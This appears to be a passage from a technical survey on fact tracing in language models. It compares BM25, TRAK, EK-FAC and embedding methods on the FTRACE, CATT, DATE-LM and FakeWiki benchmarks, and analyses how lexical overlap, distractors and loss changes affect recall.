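Deleting examples and retraining the model is a stronger test of what taught it a fact than taking one extra training step. TRAK's developers tried this on the natural half of FTRACE. Yu and colleagues report that BM25 was far better than TRAK at finding the labelled sources, but removing TRAK's top examples lowered the model's accuracy more than removing BM25's.

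Yu and colleagues ran a new version in 2026 with the 300-million-parameter model mT5-small. They selected 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning but right halfway through and at the end. The labelled sources for these facts were 11,522 training examples, about 230 per fact. Each tracing method then ranked all 1.56 million training examples for each fact. The researchers repeatedly took the 50 facts in turn, removing the next example on each fact's list, until they had removed 11,522 examples, less than 1% of the training set.

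They then fine-tuned the original model again on what was left, usually with eight different random seeds. For comparison, they retrained models on the full set with the same seeds, and these answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average. The earlier test had used the original model's 100% as the baseline, so its measure of damage from the removal included the 14 points lost through retraining alone.

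The standard loss in the table is cross-entropy, or TRAK's published equivalent. The changed loss, described earlier, removes the factor 1 − p.

| Examples removed | Labelled sources removed (%) | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled sources | 100 | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's choices | 76 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Plain gradient product, standard loss | 8 | 7 | 3.1 |
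| Plain gradient product, changed loss | 17 | 22 | 8.4 |
| TRAK, standard loss | 13 | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, changed loss | 24 | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, standard loss | 17 | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, changed loss | 27 | 44 | 15.3 |

EK-FAC reached 46 points when it also scored each example by only its ten strongest token positions. The standard errors for the 50 facts are two to five points. The figures for BM25 and the labelled sources are less certain than most because they come from three retrained models instead of eight.

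Most surprisingly, the models still answered about 77% of the questions correctly after all the labelled sources were removed. EK-FAC's choices included only 27% of those sources, yet removing its choices cut accuracy by 44 points. EK-FAC therefore comes far ahead of BM25 in this test, but it would fall far behind in a benchmark that scores methods against the labels.

The new test supports only part of the earlier finding about TRAK. With the standard loss, removing the examples TRAK chose lowered accuracy by 8 points, which was no more than removing the labelled sources did and less than the 15 points for BM25's choices. TRAK beat BM25 only with the changed loss. Other differences between the two tests might account for this. TRAK's developers averaged its scores over ten models, while Yu and colleagues used one, and the earlier test didn't remove the same number of examples for each method.

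Yu and colleagues found that the top-ranked examples included some that teach the usual pattern of answers for a relation. Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected with the changed loss also lowered scores on other facts with the same relations by 15 points, about a third of the drop on the 50 chosen facts. Scores on facts with other relations changed by at most four points. So the removal did some harm to all questions about a relation, such as birthplace, but most of the effect was specific to the tested facts.

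The models may have kept so many answers for other reasons too. T-REx may have missed some sources, which would then have stayed in the training set. The original model had also trained on Wikipedia, and Yu and colleagues required only that its first guess be wrong, so it may have partly known the facts already. Fine-tuning might then have brought out something it had already learned, in which case no set of fine-tuning examples would be the full source of the answer.

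Neither removal test used FTRACE-Synth. But a model retrained without any of the documents about a numbered entity or Quelsober should do little better than chance on questions about that subject, because it would have nowhere else to learn the answers. A high score on invented facts therefore means that a method found documents from a group the model needed, whereas a method can score high on FTRACE's natural facts by finding sentences the model mostly didn't need.

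## Three benchmarks that control for shared names and wording

Three recent benchmarks try to stop tracing methods from finding sources by matching words. In CATT, the sources can't use the query's phrasing. DATE-LM uses facts about real entities and swaps one entity for another. FakeWiki includes false sources that keep an invented name but omit the answer, as well as several rewordings of each question. BM25 still did very well in CATT and fairly well in DATE-LM. The FakeWiki experiments didn't include it.

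### A unique name without shared phrasing

In the main task of CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, Yu and colleagues trained a model on the made-up functions introduced earlier, such as f7, which returns v7 for any input. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the source documents, which are 109 to 170 words long and come in seven styles, including tutorials and cheat sheets. The prompt required the exact name f7 at every mention. It also banned the words "the output of", because every query has the form "The output of f7(67) is". A program rejected any document that left out the name or used the banned words.

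The ban removes most of the shared phrasing but leaves the shared name. With 50 functions, BM25 had a recall of 1.00 whether each function had one source or fifty. Because f7 appears only in documents that state what f7 returns, a search for the name finds every source, as it did for Quelsober when he had only one fact.

Another version of the task adds one distractor for every source. Each distractor for f7 is a single line, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that copies the query's phrasing and ends with the same answer but names a different function instead of f7. The table shows recall for different numbers of sources per function. A random ranking would score about 0.02 without distractors and 0.01 with them.

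| Method | Distractors | 1 source | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BM25 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | No | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| EK-FAC | Yes | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | No | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plain gradient product | No | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
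| Plain gradient product | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Distractors that shared the query's phrasing lowered BM25's recall by only 11 points at most while the right documents kept a unique name.

Shared input numbers may explain some of the drop in recall. Queries and distractors use inputs from 1 to 100, while the sources use inputs outside that range. With 50 sources per function there are 2,500 distractors, and about 25 of them should contain the query's number by chance. Such a distractor shares every word of the query except the function's name. A recall of 0.89 means five or six of the 50 sources fell out of the top 50, so only a few of these distractors need to outrank a source to produce that score. But the ratio of such distractors to sources stays about the same as both increase, so shared numbers alone don't explain why recall fell as the researchers added documents.

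Adding distractors reduced the embedding method's average recall from 0.10 to 0.00, and the method ranked the distractors written for a query above that query's sources almost every time. It compares the model's hidden state at the last token of the query with the state at the last token of each document, and a distractor is nearly the same sentence as the query.

### Why most gradient methods missed the name

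BM25's large lead over the gradient methods is weak evidence about rare names, because the gradient methods' scores left out the weights tied most directly to each name. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. They also trained the embedding rows of the new tokens, but they computed the attribution scores from the LoRA matrices alone. The row for f7, which only documents and queries containing that name use as input, therefore contributed nothing to any score. The name could still affect the scores through the model's other layers, but the experiment doesn't test whether a unique token helps gradient methods through its own embedding row.

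The distractors are also much shorter than the sources, at about 12 tokens compared with about 240 to 270. The standard score averages a document's gradient over its tokens, which favours a short document with one good match. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44 (averaged over the different numbers of sources). Without distractors, all the documents have similar lengths, and EK-FAC's recall was 0.59 with either method. Removing the advantage of short length therefore undid about 70% of the drop in recall caused by the distractors. No test has yet shown whether distractors with the query's phrasing would do as much harm if they were as long as the sources.

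TRAK is also hurt by its extra factor, one minus the average token probability. The factor hardly mattered in Chang and colleagues' tests, but in CATT it was about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors and only 0.007 to 0.009 for the sources, which the model had largely memorised. The distractors therefore got roughly 20 to 30 times as much weight. Removing the factor raised TRAK's average recall with distractors from 0.00 to 0.24, and to 0.40 for a version that compresses the gradients less.

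The scores near zero have at least three causes unrelated to the name: the missing embedding rows, the short distractors and, for TRAK, the extra weight on text the model predicts badly. These scores therefore don't show that gradient methods are insensitive to rare names.

### What the improved gradient scores rely on

Yu and colleagues made two changes to the gradient methods. They used the loss described earlier, which keeps the gradient from vanishing on words the model has already learned. They also scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring token positions instead of all its positions. They reasoned that only a few tokens in a source state the fact, so averaging over all of them would obscure the scores of those few.

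The next table gives recall averaged over the different numbers of sources. "Published" means the method's original loss and scoring. The routing task, which has no invented names, is discussed below.

| Method | Functions, published | Functions, changed | With distractors, published | With distractors, changed | Routing, published | Routing, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient product | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
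| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| TRAK (new loss only) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | – | 0.96 | – | 1.00 | – |

Both changes helped. In one test with distractors and 50 sources per function, the plain gradient product had recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten positions raised it to 0.30, the new loss alone raised it to 0.35, and the two together raised it to 1.00. Across all the tasks, the combination improved the six methods that had used the standard loss and could use both changes, with gains from 35 points (for TrackStar) to 72 points (for the plain gradient product).

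Near-perfect recall does not by itself show that these methods connect f7 with v7. Each function's answer is a unique token, so without distractors a method could find every source of f7 by searching for v7 alone.

The token scores fit this explanation. With the new loss, the plain gradient product placed the answer token among a document's ten highest-scoring positions 5 to 11 times as often as chance, compared with at most 1.4 times for the function's name. Position scores can't fully separate the answer from the name, because the model's hidden state at v7 also carries information about the name before it. Still, the improvement came mostly from the places where the documents state the answer.

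With distractors, v7 appears in as many wrong documents as right ones, yet the plain gradient product and EK-FAC still found nearly all the sources. They may have used the name or other context around the answer. Repetition may also have helped, because a source states the answer several times and a distractor only once, so an average over the top ten positions favours the source. A distractor that discussed g7 for a whole page and repeated v7 throughout would help separate these explanations.

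CATT's models are also unusual because they were fine-tuned on one small, repetitive dataset, which lowered their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. A model trained on ordinary text would have memorised its documents less thoroughly, so the new loss might make less difference.

### A description that works like a name

The other task in CATT has no invented names. Yu and colleagues wrote rules that sort everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Under one rule, luggage goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. Each document lists eight worked examples and then states the rule. The examples also give three irrelevant properties, such as whether the item is torn, heavy or locked.

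The queries use nouns that never appear in training. The documents might discuss a suitcase, while the query asks about a valise that is torn and heavy, has a red strap and isn't locked. The combination of properties and the phrasing of the question are also new. The property words stay the same, and each rule has its own set, so a document about luggage may mention a red strap but one about fruit won't.

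BM25 again had a recall of 1.00 at every number of sources. Changing the noun didn't lower recall, because the property words identified the right group of documents just as a name would. Three of the four properties don't affect the answer, but they help BM25 as much as the one that does. The researchers left distractors out of this task because they found it hard to write any without shared property words.

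Natural questions can have the same feature. Someone who asks where the discoverer of polonium and radium was born will find documents about Marie Curie without using her name. Replacing an invented name with a description therefore doesn't remove the shortcut if its words appear only in the sources.

The gradient methods did much worse here, even with both changes. EK-FAC reached 0.55, and no other method exceeded 0.35. One likely reason is that every rule has the same two possible answers, so the answer no longer identifies the source. In one example, the standard loss gave its highest scores to item names such as "suitcase" and ranked a true source 1,499th out of 1,500. The new loss raised that source to 12th and moved the highest scores to "Cedar" and "Birch", but those words also appear in the documents for every other rule.

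The two tasks differ in other ways that could also explain the gap. A rule is harder to learn than a constant, and the models answered 69% of routing questions correctly with three documents per rule and 96% with fifty. Even so, gradient methods came close to BM25 only in the task where each fact had its own answer token.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that BM25's success is a limitation and call for datasets in which shared words aren't a reliable shortcut. CATT shows that phrasing has little effect on BM25 when each fact has its own name or vocabulary. Every version of both tasks has one or the other, so CATT can't test how BM25 would do without either.

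### Swapping one real entity for another

In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues argue that BM25 and embedding methods do well on earlier benchmarks because the documents labelled as sources share so many words with the queries. Their test uses facts about real entities from an existing dataset. They replace selected entities in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. The tracing method has to find these changed documents, which give a consistent but false account.

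The fact is new, because no other document should state it. But unlike most planted facts, it uses ordinary names, so nobody could find the source by searching for "Google" alone.

Recall@50 in the table must be the share of all true sources found, because a method couldn't have an MRR of 0.77 if only 30% of its queries had a source in the top 50. The embedding method compares hidden states of the model under study. LESS compares compressed gradients, and DataInf is a faster approximation to influence functions. DataInf and EK-FAC needed too many computing resources to run on the largest model.

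| Method | Recall@50, Pythia 1B | Recall@50, Llama 1B | Recall@50, Llama 8B | MRR, Pythia 1B | MRR, Llama 1B | MRR, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Embeddings | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Normalised gradient product | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
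| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 0.765 | 0.785 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 0.766 | 0.881 | – |

The table only partly supports Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat BM25 and embeddings. Every gradient method has a higher Recall@50 than BM25 on the two smaller models. By MRR, however, BM25 scores slightly higher than three of the five gradient methods on Pythia, and on the largest model it beats the plain gradient product by 0.826 to 0.303. The embedding method's Recall@50 on the largest model is 0.625, almost the same as the best gradient method's 0.626.

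BM25's score also varies from 0.683 to 0.826 between models, although BM25 doesn't use the model. The queries or documents must therefore differ between models, so it's safer to compare methods on one model than one method across models.

### Whether the swap removes the overlap

Suppose a document says "Windows was developed by Microsoft" and the researchers change "Microsoft" to "Google". The document can share words with the query in its subject ("Windows"), its phrasing ("was developed by") and its answer. Swapping the answer, as here, leaves the subject and the phrasing unchanged.

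What happens to the answer depends on which one the query contains:

| Text | Subject matches | Answer matches if the query has "Google" | Answer matches if the query has "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed source: "Windows was developed by Google" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unchanged document: "Windows was developed by Microsoft" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Document on another Google product | No | Yes | No |

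If the query contains the new answer, the changed source still matches it in all three places, and the answer is a better clue than before because few other documents would mention both Windows and Google. If the query contains the old answer, the swap removes one match and steers BM25 towards documents that mention Microsoft. The new answer is the natural choice for fact tracing because the model learns it from the changed documents. With that choice, the design moves the overlap to the new answer word rather than removing it.

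BM25's results also suggest that a good deal of overlap survived. Its MRR of between 0.68 and 0.83 means that it usually ranked a true source at or near the top, but its low Recall@50 shows that it missed most of the others. One would expect this if some sources shared many words with the query and the rest were harder to match, as with the aliases in FTRACE-Synth.

In earlier tests, BM25 and embeddings often beat gradient methods. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to lexical overlap, which they say the swap breaks. But the swap also makes the facts new to the model, which could have helped the gradient methods, since they get only a weak signal from facts a model has already learned. The results can't show how much each change contributed.

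DATE-LM also has a task about unsafe training examples, which gives some evidence that gradient methods respond to surface style. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method found them. They then added safe answers to similar requests, which look like the unsafe examples but have the opposite intent. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and summarise precision at every level of recall.

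| Method | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Plain gradient product, Pythia 1B | 0.522 | 0.326 |
| Embeddings, Llama 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |

The gradient and embedding methods often picked the safe lookalikes, while the classifier's results barely changed. This shows that a document resembling the query can mislead even methods that don't count words, though the test didn't involve fact tracing or depend on names.

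### How FakeWiki changes the documents

Li and colleagues built FakeWiki from the 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles described earlier. For each article, a language model wrote five questions of up to 20 words, with answers of up to five words. The researchers then had a model write several other versions of the article:

| Version | What the prompt asked for | Invented name | Counts as a source? |
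|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The same content in different words and a different structure | Probably kept | Yes |
| Hidden facts | An article on an unrelated invented subject, with each answer tucked into an aside | Probably gone | Yes |
| False source | The smallest edits that make all five questions unanswerable | Kept exactly | No |

The false sources address a weakness of most planted tests. If the original article says that Quelsober was born in Warsaw, the false source is also about Quelsober but omits or changes his birthplace. A method that only looks for his name can't tell the two apart. Including the answer in the query gives the true source only a modest advantage, as the BM25 examples showed.

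The hidden-fact articles are the only versions designed to break the link between the name and the answer. Their prompt includes the requirement that a simple keyword search shouldn't find the fact, and it lists puns, footnotes and acrostics as possible hiding places. A model probably wouldn't learn much about Quelsober from an acrostic in an article about architecture, but the benchmark still counts these articles as true sources.

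The scoring makes the hidden-fact articles and the false sources less demanding than they look. FakeWiki mainly reports the lenient form of Recall@10, in which finding one source is enough. A method can get full marks by finding the original article, which contains the name, without finding any of the hidden-fact articles. A false source that ranks first pushes the original down only one place, so a search for the name could still succeed by returning both versions in the top ten, unless the article has many false sources.

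Recall@1 is a stricter test. With plain questions to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best baseline ranked a true source in the top ten for 43.1% of queries but first for only 12.5%. False sources may account for part of that gap, though Li and colleagues don't report how often a false source ranked first.

The question-writing prompt doesn't forbid the invented name either. Each question has to make sense without the article, so many questions probably include the name.

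### Reworded questions and trained rankers

Li and colleagues also reworded each question in four ways, by replacing some of its words, placing it in a scenario, surrounding it with filler, and asking it indirectly. They asked nine fine-tuned models every version and tried to trace each response. The table gives Recall@10 in percent, averaged over the models.

| Question | Best of 11 baselines | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
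|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| In a scenario | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| With filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The researchers picked the best baseline separately for each model and type of question, which favors the baselines. SteerFuse and ScoringModel are the researchers' own methods.

SteerFuse combines two scores. One comes from an ordinary text encoder, which compares the document with the question and answer. The other compares the model's average hidden state while reading the document with the output-matrix rows for the words in its response. This approximates how much the document would push the model towards that response. The text encoder accounted for about 96% of the benefit from combining the scores. The hidden states helped mainly when words in the question had been replaced, adding about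 7.5 points.

ScoringModel is a small neural network that ranks documents. It turns the response and each document into vectors, using the model's hidden states, a text encoder or both. It learns to place a response close to its true sources and far from other documents, including the false sources. The researchers trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

As with DPR, training on similar questions probably helped ScoringModel. That wasn't enough by itself, since a baseline encoder tuned on the same kind of data found only 17.4% of sources for plain questions to Qwen3. But ScoringModel was also trained on false sources produced with the same prompt as those in the test, so it may have learned to recognise traces of that editing as well as missing answers. Testing it on false sources written by a different method would show whether it had.

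### Whether FakeWiki weakens word matching

Li and colleagues designed FakeWiki to weaken lexical shortcuts. The low baseline scores are some evidence that they succeeded, but the baselines don't include BM25, the method most likely to exploit those shortcuts. The main results and the tables for individual models also omit gradient methods. Nine of the eleven baselines use embeddings, and the other two use MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much two texts overlap.

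MinHash found between 0.0% and 0.5% of sources across all the models and question types. That is no better than guessing, since ten articles picked at random from 3,537 would include the right one about 0.3% of the time. The length of the texts is probably to blame. MinHash estimates the number of items two texts share, divided by the number of different items in the two combined. It works on short runs of tokens, but the arithmetic is easier to see with single words:

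- An article might contain 250 different words. If it includes all five words of an answer, the overlap is 5/250, or 0.02.
- If it also includes all 20 words of the question, the overlap is 25/250, or 0.10.

So even a perfect match gets a low score. MinHash estimates the overlap from a sample, and when the values are this small, sampling error can easily hide the difference between a source and an unrelated article. Longer runs of tokens make the problem worse, because one changed word can break a match. MinHash suits comparisons between texts of similar length, and the researchers also used it to remove near-duplicate articles.

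Unlike MinHash, BM25 doesn't divide by the size of the two texts' combined vocabulary, and it gives a rare name a large weight. In CATT, it found sources of about 140 words from queries of a few words. MinHash's failure on FakeWiki is therefore almost no evidence of how BM25 would do. BM25 would probably do well on plain questions that name their subject, at least by the lenient Recall@10.

The embedding results give some indirect support for this. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one off-the-shelf encoder found 7.3% of sources from the response alone and 70.9% when it also had the question, so the question must contain strong clues to the source, either the name or the topic. For TinyLlama, the smallest family tested, the same encoder reached 77.1% with the plain question, just below the 78.2% reached by ScoringModel, a ranker trained for the task.

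### Reworded questions also change the answers

Rewording a question changes both what the tracing method reads and what the model writes, so the fall from 55.7% to 12.0% on indirect questions may not be due only to the baselines' dependence on wording. If a model misunderstands an indirect question and answers incorrectly, the article with the right answer may not be the source of its response, but a method that fails to find that article would still be scored as wrong.

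Replacing words in the questions changed Qwen2.5 7B's responses a great deal. When an encoder searched with the response alone, it found 7.3% of sources for plain questions and 59.2% for questions with replaced words. The encoder and articles were the same, and the question could affect the ranking only by changing the response, so the new responses must have contained far more useful text. Perhaps the model restated the question or the fact before answering, whereas it had answered plain questions with a short phrase.

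When the same encoder was given both the question and the response, its recall on those questions fell from 70.9% to 18.3%. The replaced words in the question probably misled it, even though the response alone had become more useful for tracing. The rewording can therefore make tracing easier or harder for reasons that have little to do with lexical shortcuts.

On indirect questions, the scores in the table fell by 78% for the best baselines, 79% for SteerFuse and 77% for ScoringModel. If the loss of shared words were the main cause, ScoringModel should have dropped less, because it was trained to look past surface resemblance. The similar drops are consistent with a common cause, such as responses that no longer contain the fact, but they don't prove one, because ScoringModel also relies partly on text similarity.

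Li and colleagues don't split their recall scores by whether the model answered correctly. Doing so would help explain why recall falls on indirect questions. If recall stayed near 12% even when the model answered correctly, the question's wording would be the likely cause. If it returned to about 55%, the model's mistakes would explain most of the fall.

### The cues each benchmark leaves in place

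The table compares what the researchers changed in each test with how BM25 performed.

| Test | Name | Phrasing | Answer | Documents with the right name but the wrong fact | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATT, functions | Unique token in the query and every source | Query's main phrase banned from sources | Unique to each function | None | Recall 1.00 |
| CATT, functions with distractors | As above | Distractors copy the query | Distractors share it | None | Recall 0.89 to 1.00 |
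| CATT, routing | New noun in the query | Rephrased, but unique property words shared | Same two answers for every rule | None | Recall 1.00 |
| DATE-LM | Real, ordinary names | Left in place | Swapped for a related entity | Possible, not separately measured | MRR 0.68 to 0.83 |
| FakeWiki | Invented, kept in most sources | Paraphrased articles and reworded questions | Removed from false sources | Yes | Not reported |

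BM25 should do worst on documents that contain the right name but the wrong fact. CATT has no such documents, because its distractors always name a different function. FakeWiki has at least one for every article, but it has no BM25 score. The closest evidence is still Chen and colleagues' test, which used real names and contradictory Wikipedia passages. In that test, BM25 did much worse than a language model that read the passages.

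None of the three benchmarks changes how rare a name is while keeping everything else the same. CATT could do this by adding documents about who wrote f7 or when programmers should avoid it, each as long as the documents that state what f7 returns. The name would then match many documents that don't answer the query. Increasing the number of these added documents from zero to several hundred would show how much of BM25's perfect recall came from having only one fact per name. Including the embedding rows in the gradient scores would address the same question for gradient-based methods.

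A direct first test of whether FakeWiki weakens the shortcut would be to run BM25 on its plain questions and count how often BM25 ranks a false source above every true one. This requires no new documents and should take little compute. In CATT, BM25 took a few seconds per model on an ordinary processor, while the EK-FAC runs on the largest pools took about 39 hours on a high-end graphics card.
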